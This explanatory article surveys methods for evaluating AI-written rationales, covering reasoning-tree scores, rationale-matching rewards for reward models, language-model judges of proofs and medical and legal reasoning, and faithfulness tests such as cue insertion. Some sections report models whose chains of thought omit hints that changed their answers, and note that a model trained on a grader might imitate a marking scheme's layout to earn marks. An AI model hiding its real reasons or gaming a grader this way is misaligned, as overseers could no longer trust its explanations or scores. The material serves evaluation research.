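1. Did the model use the right leaves?
2. Does each step combine the right inputs?
3. Is each intermediate conclusion close enough in meaning to its counterpart, according to the trained similarity scorer BLEURT?

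Each check produces an F1 score, and the tree counts as fully correct only if all three are perfect. Dalvi and colleagues trained a model to write such trees. In the easiest version of the task, they gave it exactly the facts it needed. Its F1 was 99% for leaves but only 52% for steps, and 35% of its trees were fully correct.

Checking the steps catches a fault that joint scores such as those of FEVER and HotpotQA cannot detect. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right facts but combined them wrongly, concluding that the person outside could see the person inside, which contradicts the correct answer.

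But the check on steps also rejects sound reasoning. Suppose the reference combines three facts into the conclusion in a single step. A model that combines two of them first and then adds the third makes an equally good argument, but it scores 100% for leaves and 0% for steps. People who read 50 of the trees in the easiest task accepted 58% of them, compared with 35.6% under the automatic score. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 71%), but the difference is too large to be only noise.

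This happened even though Dalvi and colleagues had tried to leave the model only one route. In the easiest version they supplied only the necessary facts, and in the hardest they removed facts similar to those in the reference tree. On open questions with several valid routes, the score would presumably reject more good arguments. The check on meaning, which uses BLEURT, instead accepts some wrong conclusions. On 300 hand-scored examples it had a specificity of 0.80, so it accepted about one wrong conclusion in five.

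### Matching individual reasons

The most thorough recent attempt at matching, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares reasons instead of steps and uses a language model to decide whether two reasons are the same. It studies models that choose the better of two responses, as in the benchmark above. Developers use such models as reward models, which means they train other models on their verdicts. A reward model that chooses well for poor reasons might fail on new kinds of response.

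The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split these explanations into "atomic" reasons that each make one specific point, merge duplicates, and drop vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better". They kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven reasons each and called the result HelpSteer3-Atomic. They read 93 of the lists of reasons and found them true to the original explanations.

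The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In the evaluation, every model's list had a fixed length, such as five reasons. A second language model does the matching by scoring each human reason from 0 to 1 for how fully one of the tested model's reasons expresses it. A vague remark gets 0. Each reason on either list can be matched only once, so one sweeping statement can't match several human reasons.

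Let S be the highest total score that any such pairing can achieve, and H the number of human reasons. Then

Rationale Consistency = the average of S / H over all comparisons

If a comparison has three human reasons and the model only partly expresses one of them, earning 0.25, its score for that comparison is 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08. The formula measures only recall, so a model that recovers three reasons and invents two more scores the same as one that recovers three and adds two good ones. If a model can list only five reasons, it cannot score above 5/7, or about 0.71, on a comparison with seven human reasons.

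In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags.
- A exceeds the character limit.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both from 2025, also preferred B. The o3 model recovered every reason except the hashtags, for a score of 0.75, while o3-mini recovered none and gave weak reasons instead. It praised B's emojis and clear labels, and it credited B with describing its advertisements as "Under 100 Characters" without checking how long either response's advertisements were.

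Across 19 models, Rationale Consistency generally rose with verdict accuracy, but it separated the strongest models more clearly than accuracy did. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher than models whose verdicts were almost as accurate. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, though their accuracy was similar. Even the best models scored only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. Replacing the matching model with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, left the scores nearly unchanged (R², the share of variation the two sets of scores have in common, was 0.983). The ranking of models was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The measure is therefore stable, but the first check would not reveal a mistake that both matching models make, and neither check shows that the human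 list is the right standard.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons in training. One copy of a model received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. For another copy, they multiplied that reward by a second one for its reasons:

reward = verdict reward × reasons reward

A wrong verdict therefore earned nothing, and so did a right verdict with no matching reasons.

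The reasons reward is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the list. At each position with a match, the program computes the share of reasons up to that point that match. It adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, a list whose first and third reasons match scores (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the first and second match instead, the list scores (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.50.

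| Training | Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3-Atomic | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdict × reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone moved the model's reasons further from the experts'. The combined reward raised consistency from 25% to 37% on the kind of data used in training but barely helped on creative writing.

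The models' verdicts are better evidence, because scoring them doesn't depend on matching anyone's reasons. Adding the reward for reasons made the verdicts more accurate. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, the larger of two models scored 82.0% after the combined training and 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences, the scores were 87.1% and 84.9%. The smaller model also improved on both tests.

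### Different reasons or wrong reasons?

Wang and colleagues say that models with accurate verdicts but low Rationale Consistency are caught in a "deceptive alignment trap". In AI safety, deceptive alignment usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different goals, but they use the term for a reward model that picks the right label for the wrong reasons. Their measure shows only that a model listed different reasons from the experts. That isn't evidence of hidden goals, and it doesn't establish that the model's reasons are wrong, because different reasons can be good ones.

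A true observation that the experts left out receives the same mark as a false one. In one of the paper's examples, a response describing a video-game character had "novelists" instead of "movelist" and "Valcia" instead of "Valencia". The model trained on verdicts alone pointed out both errors but scored 0, because the experts had listed other faults. In another example, the same kind of model also scored 0 after praising a command-line option that, according to the experts, does not exist.

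The human lists are also selective, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only criticisms. A model that explains its choice by describing what the better response did well can therefore match very little. The share of reasons that merely praised one response rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts alone, and fell to 0.05% after the combined training. Wang and colleagues take the fall as a sign of better reasoning, and some of it may be, but a reward that almost never credits praise would teach a model to stop praising anyway. The creative-writing lists do include strengths, which may be one reason the gain there was so small.

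The best score of about 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score. Each list in HelpSteer3-Atomic can combine comments from several evaluators, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of its reasons a single expert would give. In a published example about a false claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister, the list has three reasons, but the third evaluator's comment, as printed, contains only one of them, so that evaluator would score 0.33. This is only one case, but if it is at all typical, the best models may already match the lists about as well as individual experts do.

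A match also doesn't show that a reason influenced the verdict. In the advertisement example, the fourth human "reason" is a fault in the response the experts preferred, so it cannot be why they preferred it, yet o3 earned credit for noticing it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts inconsistent with the reasons it listed. A model can evidently learn to write the expected reasons without basing its verdict on them.

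Testing the faithfulness of o3-mini's reasons would take an experiment, such as removing the emojis and labels from response B to see whether the model still prefers it.

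## Grading explanations with a language model as judge

How well a judge's marks agree with experts' marks depends heavily on what the judge receives besides the question and the rationale. Three set-ups are common:

- No reference. The judge has to work out for itself what a good rationale would contain, and returns a mark or a verdict.
- A reference rationale, split into steps. The judge decides for each step whether the model's rationale supports it, and the score is the share of steps that get a "yes".
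- A problem-specific rubric. The judge receives a marking scheme for this particular question and returns a total.

Testers can also combine a reference with a rubric, or split the work among several judges that each look for one kind of fault, as IneqMath does.

A rubric prompt for the question whether 91 is prime might read:

> The question is whether 91 is prime. The model answered "not prime" and gave the rationale below. Mark the rationale out of 4. Give 2 marks for a true statement that settles the question, such as a factorisation, and 2 marks for drawing the conclusion that follows from it. Accept any valid method. If the rationale contradicts itself or its answer, give at most 1 mark. Quote the first false step before you give the mark.

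Rationale D was "91 equals 7 times 13, so it has no divisor other than 1 and itself." A correct verdict would quote everything after the comma, point out that 7 also divides 91, and give 1 mark. Because the judge has to quote the faulty step, a person can check the verdict in seconds.

A judge that checks D against the reference step by step would find the factorisation but not the conclusion, and give it 1 out of 2. As with any list of key points, the judge checks only the listed steps, so a rationale that stated both and then falsely added that all odd numbers are composite would still score 2 out of 2.

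### MedThink-Bench

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison of judges with and without a reference. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 medical questions that require several steps of reasoning. Two physicians annotated each question with the expected steps, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their answers.

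The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When given a reference, it checked each expert step in turn. When not given one, it estimated how many steps the question required and counted how many the rationale covered. Experts scored the same rationales, and Zhou and colleagues computed Pearson correlations between the experts' scores and each automatic score.

| Method | Models' average scores | Correlation with experts |
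|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | |
| Judge with reference | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without reference | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Text similarity (five measures) | 0.55 to 0.63 for BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o-mini gave every model a high score and barely distinguished good rationales from bad ones. Text similarity was little better. BERTScore gave its highest average to Med42-70B, the model the experts ranked last.

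The experts and the judge with a reference agreed partly because they did the same task, which was to check which of the annotated steps a rationale contained. The judge without a reference had to guess what those steps were. The correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 therefore show that an inexpensive model can check for listed steps about as a physician would, but not that the share of listed steps is a good measure of reasoning.

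In one published case, a patient in hospital after a stroke develops pneumonia, and the question asks for the most likely cause. The model chose the wrong bacterium but scored 2 out of 3 because it recognised that the infection was bacterial and caught in hospital. That partial credit seems fair. But the model also called a white-cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although it is within the normal adult range, and lost no points for this mistake.

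The same limitation may help explain an odd result. Both the experts and the judge gave MedGemma-27B the best reasoning score, yet it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly but scored lower on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can come with a partly correct rationale. Alternatively, MedGemma may just have written down more of the expected steps.

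The choice of judge made little difference, provided the judge was not too small. On rationales from Llama 3.3 70B, seven judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages of 0.70 to 0.89. Across five rewordings of the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average ranged only from 0.54 to 0.57.

The judge was also much faster than the human graders. Human grading took 3,708 minutes on average, a judge with 70 billion parameters took 311 minutes, and all the text-similarity measures together took 9 minutes. If each figure covers one model's 500 rationales, an expert spent about seven and a half minutes on each rationale and the judge took about 37 seconds.

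### Judging proofs with a marking scheme

Proofs are harder to grade, because one false step can invalidate an argument that covers every expected point. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the available solutions. For one polynomial problem, reducing the problem to a simpler case earns 1 mark, and three later stages earn 2 marks each. A proof with a flawed key lemma gets at most 5, and a proof consisting only of examples gets 0. The experts treated the schemes as guides and gave credit for other valid methods.

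The table shows how far each judge's marks were from the experts' marks, on average.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

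Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six judges more generous. This helped o3, which had been slightly too harsh, and hurt the other five.

As with MedThink-Bench, the judges had the advantage of using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its marks agreed less well with the experts'. A tester who writes a new rubric will probably see somewhat worse agreement than the table shows.

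The final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run. It came within one mark of the experts on 78% of proofs, while pairs of experts came within one mark of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one expert had marked.

ProofGrader's worst mistakes included giving credit to false arguments because they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used impressive techniques. It also treated fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as small gaps in justification. It gave too little credit about as often as too much, typically because it deducted marks twice for one flaw or demanded a justification for every trivial step.

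Even so, the grader was good at choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems, it picked one of 16 proofs by o3. Experts gave the chosen proofs an average mark of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. The proofs chosen by a judge that could only label them correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, since it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. But o3 had not been trained to score well with this grader. If developers trained a model on ProofGrader's marks, the model might learn to imitate the layout of a marking scheme, because the layout alone sometimes earns marks.

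### How often judges pass flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. They gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing mark of at least 0.9.

The table gives the results for three judges. The figures for agreement and kappa follow from the published pass rates and error rates.

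| Judge | Proofs passed (%) | Flawed proofs passed (%) | Agreement with experts (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 82 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 79 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 74 | 0.28 |
| Passing everything | 100 | 100 | 68 | 0 |

Even the best of these judges passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts' only because it also failed 12.3% of the proofs they had passed, which offset some of the flawed proofs it passed. A pass rate similar to the experts' is therefore poor evidence that a judge grades proofs accurately.

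The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, marks were too high on average, by 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept standard steps without a full derivation, while the models require one. A judge validated on one branch of mathematics may thus be biased in another, and in the opposite direction.

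Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that more detailed instructions bring diminishing returns. But the experts had marked only by the more permissive rubric, so a judge that fully followed the stricter one should have agreed with them less. The result suggests that the judge largely failed to apply the extra rules. GPT-5.2 Pro had a rubric in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics are useless or contradict the large benefit of marking schemes for competition proofs.

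### Small judges and frontier judges

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones. Each model labelled competition proofs from three datasets as correct or incorrect. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The small judges were much less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed. The small models trailed the leading models by up to about 25% on this measure. They also accepted flawed proofs about 13% more often, but rejected correct ones at nearly the same rate. The small judges in MedThink-Bench were too generous as well.

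Naik and colleagues found two typical ways in which a judge accepts a bad proof. Sometimes it repeats the flawed step and agrees with it. At other times it fills in a missing argument and then passes the proof as if the argument had been there. One of their remedies makes use of this gap-filling by prompting the judge to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

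Prompts can also make a judge too strict. An existing prompt that required step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs, and it cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues used another model to search for a better set of prompts. The resulting panel has 12 runs, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised prompts, such as one for checking whether the proof uses theorems properly. A proof passes if at least eight runs accept it.

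With this panel, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the proofs collected by Ma and colleagues rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. That is about as good as the leading models, though the panel takes 12 calls per proof. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability needed to grade proofs. The evidence supports this for competition problems, which have short proofs that use familiar techniques. Naik and colleagues did not test university-level proofs, on which GPT-5.2 Pro's balanced accuracy was only about 77%, going by the rates Gonzalez and colleagues published.

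### When the experts disagree

A language model that grades legal reasoning is harder to validate than one that grades proofs, because lawyers may not agree about whether an argument is thorough, while mathematicians usually agree about whether a proof works. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict the outcome of recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and explain its predictions.

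The court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, who could refer to the court's own reasoning, rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly GPT-5.4 dealt with each question. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same. The students rated responses to 22 cases.

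The judges' ratings agreed with one another more than the students' did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students). But each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating, with rank correlations from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Agreement among judges may therefore reflect a bias that people don't share.

Alpha was only 0.09 even though the students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Most ratings were 4 or 5. If three people chose between 4 and 5 by tossing coins, they would always be within one point of each other, but alpha would be about 0. Raina and colleagues call the low alpha an artefact of this narrow range and describe the students' agreement as strong. That is fair for the general level of quality, but the ratings contain little information about which responses were better than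 others, which is what a correlation with the judges measures.

Noisy human ratings also limit how well any judge can do. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of n raters from the agreement r between single raters:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three raters and r = 0.09, the reliability of their average score is 0.27 / 1.18, or about 0.23. The highest correlation one could expect with that average is the square root of 0.23, about 0.48. This is only a rough guide, because it treats alpha as if it were a correlation. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks less weak against a maximum of 0.48 than against 1.

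The students and the judges did rank Raina and colleagues' three prompts in the same order. Both rated the responses highest when the prompt included an expert's description of the court's method, and lowest when it included no guidance. A judge may therefore be useful for comparing systems even when its marks for individual rationales are unreliable.

Better reasoning was not clearly linked to more accurate predictions. Across 60 responses, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08. The 95% confidence interval was about −0.18 to 0.33 and the ratings were noisy, so a modest link remains possible. Accuracy was also a poor measure here, because always predicting a violation would have been right in 77% of cases, and GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82%, depending on the prompt.

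When experts disagree this much, testers can still compare a judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this for ratings of answers to questions about culture. For the quality of the answer, average agreement between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the agreement between two people. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people.

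Such comparisons have to measure the judge and the people against the same target. An average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a judge tends to correlate better with the average than with any individual. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that a judge seemed better than a person when judges were compared with the average and people with one another, but the advantage disappeared when both were compared with the same target. The human-rights figures of 0.33 and 0.09 have the same mismatch, so they do not show that GPT-5.5's ratings correlate better with the students' ratings than the students' ratings do with each other.

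Another solution is to ask the judge something that a program can verify. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers explanations of why a system denied a request. Three judges rated whether the stated reasons were true. They approved nearly everything, and their AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a good explanation gets a higher rating than a bad one, and guessing scores 0.5. The judges also rated whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, which a program can check exactly. On that question, one judge reached an AUROC of 0.97. The exact check was necessary to know which judge and which question to trust.

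### Does the rationale support the answer?

A judge can also check whether the rationale leads to the answer the model gave, regardless of the reference. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) remove the final answer from the model's response. An evaluator then reads the question and the remaining text and picks the option that the text supports, or "inconclusive". If the evaluator's choice differs from the model's answer, the rationale does not support that answer. Hiding the answer matters because an evaluator who knows it can easily read it into a vague argument.

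The check is separate from whether the answer is right, so there are four possible results. On the 91 question they might look like this:

| Model's answer | Rationale supports it | Rationale does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not prime" (right) | "91 equals 7 times 13, so it has another divisor" | D: "...so it has no divisor other than 1 and itself" |
| "Prime" (wrong) | "Nothing but 1 and 91 divides 91" | "91 equals 7 times 13" |

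Rationale B would pass this check, because its false rule about numbers that end in 1 does lead to "not prime".

Ovalle and colleagues applied the check to about 66,000 responses that six models gave to questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the responses into English and used Llama 4 Scout as the evaluator. The table gives the percentage of rationales from three of the models that did not support the model's answer.

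| Model | English | Spanish | Ukrainian | Arabic | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 |

For every model, the average was at least 1.8 times as high in the four languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. Ovalle and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason less coherently in those languages. Some of the difference could come from the translation, though the researchers checked a small sample of it by hand.

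The evaluator's own knowledge is a bigger problem. Llama 4 Scout can answer 87% of the English questions on its own, so it may pick the right option even when the rationale doesn't support that option. It would then miss bad rationales for right answers and wrongly flag coherent rationales for wrong ones. The results for Llama 3.3 70B in English fit this pattern, as the check flagged 10.6% of the rationales for wrong answers but about 1.8% of those for right answers. Ovalle and colleagues suggest instead that the model was less certain when it was wrong, and both explanations may be partly true.

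The human check on the evaluator covered only 24 items. The evaluator chose the same option as people on 15 of them, with a kappa of 0.53. The two human annotators agreed more closely with each other on the choice of answer, with a kappa of 0.70, but their kappa was only 0.39 on whether the reasoning was coherent.

Hiding the image from evaluators makes it harder for them to answer a question about it from their own knowledge. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a judge and five people inferred the answer from the question and the rationale without seeing the image, so they usually had to rely on the rationale. The judge and the people agreed on 83.3% of 250 items. The judge recovered the tested model's answer 94.3% of the time, and the people did so 86.2% of the time. This difference could mean that the judge read more carefully or that it filled gaps in the same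 way as the tested model.

A rationale can pass this check and still be unfaithful, because a model can choose an answer first and then write an argument that implies it. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes also changing a key step to see whether the answer changes. Judges that classify rationales as faithful by reading them also need to be validated.

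To combine several checks into one score, Shukla and colleagues prefer a geometric mean to an ordinary average. If a rationale scores 0.9 on three checks and 0 on the fourth, its ordinary average is 0.68, which might still pass. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so it is 0 if any score is 0. They had not yet reported results, but the choice makes sense for soundness, since good style can't make up for a false premise.

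### Using a judge responsibly

The judge should have a reference solution or a problem-specific rubric wherever one exists. Either one made all six judges of competition proofs more accurate, and a good rubric helped more than a reference solution. The rubric should give full credit for other valid methods, and it should penalise false statements as well as reward expected ones.

People should then grade a sample without seeing the judge's marks. The sample is often too small. In *Solver to System* (2026), an expert audited 20 of a judge's assessments of why models had called a piece of scientific code faulty, and agreed with at least 90% of them on the two main labels. With 18 agreements out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a kappa above 0.66 in a larger check of 355 reasoning steps. But a single medical student did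 all the human grading, so the check doesn't show how well two people would have agreed.

Flawed rationales matter most in the sample because judges usually err by passing them. If experts fail a third of the rationales, a sample of 200 contains about 65 flawed ones. An estimate that the judge passes 38% of flawed rationales would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Using judges from different developers helps mainly because people can then read the rationales on which the judges disagree. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence, as the human-rights cases show. Judges from the same family as the tested model also deserve some suspicion, though the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 marks too many, while o3 was slightly harsh on its own. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism after allowing for the quality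 of the proofs.

Finally, testers should report the judge's error rates along with its scores, because readers can use them to correct the scores. If leniency is the share of flawed rationales that the judge passes, and harshness is the share of sound ones that it fails, then

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − leniency) / (1 − leniency − harshness)

When GPT-5.2 Pro judged university-level proofs, its leniency was 0.38 and its harshness about 0.09. If it passed 80% of one model's proofs and 60% of another's, the corrected rates would be about 79% and 42%. The judge's errors would hide nearly half of the difference between the models. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' proofs, so the human-graded sample should include proofs from each.

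## Testing whether a stated rationale is faithful

Matching the reference and being faithful are separate properties of a rationale, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives an example of each for the question "Is 91 prime?"

| | Matches the reference | Does not match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model finds that 7 divides 91 and writes A | The model applies its false rule about final digits and writes B |
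| Unfaithful | The model guesses "not prime" and writes A | The model copies "not prime" from a hint in the question and writes B |

Comparing a rationale with the reference shows whether it is sound (the columns) but not whether it is faithful (the rows). The rationale in the top right cell accurately reports a bad reason. It should fail on soundness, but it would help anyone trying to repair the model, because it states a false rule that will also give wrong answers for 11 and 31. The rationale in the bottom left cell would get full marks and hide the fact that the model guessed.

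Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers work out what ought to happen if a rationale is faithful and check whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use by 2020 relied on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
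- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

None of these assumptions is strictly true. For example, two programs can use different methods to test for primes and still agree on every number. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that the second assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it. The main tests for language models are newer, but most are also better at disproving faithfulness than proving it.

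| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue insertion | Adds a hint to the question | Whether the answer follows the hint and the rationale mentions it |
| Counterfactual edit | Adds or removes a detail in the question | Whether the answer changes and the rationale mentions the detail |
| Truncation or corruption | Shortens or falsifies the rationale | Whether the answer changes |
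| Unlearning | Weakens one reasoning step inside the model | Whether the answer changes |
| Simulation | Shows an observer the rationale | Whether the observer predicts the model's other answers better |

### Inserting a cue

In a cue test, the tester asks each question with and without a hint that favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the rationale does not mention the hint, the rationale has left out something that influenced the model.

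For the 91 question, the cue might be "A mathematics professor thinks that 91 is prime." Suppose a model answers "not prime" without the cue, but with it answers "prime" and explains that no small number divides 91. Someone who read only the rationale would see an arithmetic mistake and would not know that the cue had changed the model's answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the cue was a bias towards a certain answer in the worked examples before the question. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, using cues such as a statement that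 a Stanford professor favours option D. These models did not always report a cue's influence either.

Testers usually summarise the results as an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = rationales that mention the cue / answers that the cue changed

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, 50 answers change when the cue is added, and 15 of those 50 rationales mention the cue. The rate is 30%. The other 950 questions are excluded because their answers show no influence to report. Some answers also change by chance, since many models' answers vary from one run to the next. If 10 of the 50 changes were due to chance, a model whose rationales mentioned every real influence would score only 80%. The tester can estimate how often answers change by chance by asking the original question twice.

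A low acknowledgement rate shows that rationales omit this kind of influence, but the stated reasons may still be genuine, since a cue and an argument can both affect an answer. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because a model may mention the cue just by restating the whole question.

The main limit of this test is that the cues are artificial. Whether a model discloses a professor's suggestion may not show how accurately it reports its reasoning on ordinary problems. The test also stops working once models learn to ignore such cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

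### Editing a detail of the question

A tester can also change an ordinary detail that ought to matter. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) does this by inserting words. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model classified the pair as neutral, since not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but its explanation, "a man is not a tall person", did not mention the word "blue", which had changed the prediction.

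Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to find insertions that change a prediction, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. The table gives the combined results of both methods for the model set-up with the highest overall rate on each dataset. In the ComVE dataset, the task is to identify which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

| Dataset | Questions with an insertion that changed the prediction (%) | Of those, rationale omitted the insertion (%) | Share of all questions (%) |
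|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67 | 55 | 37 |
| CoS-E | 67 | 88 | 59 |
| ComVE | 62 | 84 | 52 |

The middle column of figures is the most informative. The last column depends on how many insertions the researchers tried, since trying more would probably expose more omissions. Atanasova and colleagues also warn against reading that column as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The high figure for CoS-E may partly reflect the poor explanations in that dataset, because a model that learns to write almost nothing will leave out most insertions. The models were versions of T5-base, which was small even by 2023 standards.

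An omission also doesn't prove that the inserted word was itself the reason for the new answer. Adding "blue" might have made the model focus more on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare and leave the question to future work.

The researchers also tested whether a model's stated reason, posed as a new question, led to the same verdict. One model explained a "neutral" verdict with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", however, it answered that the second sentence follows from the first. The stated reason did not lead to the verdict it was supposed to explain. On e-SNLI, the researchers could build such pairs for 39% to 45% of the questions, and roughly a fifth of the pairs produced a different verdict.

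### Removing an object from a picture

A rationale can pass the insertion test simply by repeating the whole question, because it will then mention any inserted word. A later version therefore checks whether rationales mention a detail more often when it matters more to the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this version to eight open models that take both images and text.

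An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the model answers the same question about both pictures. The researchers measure how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers have moved:

shift = half the sum of the absolute changes in probability

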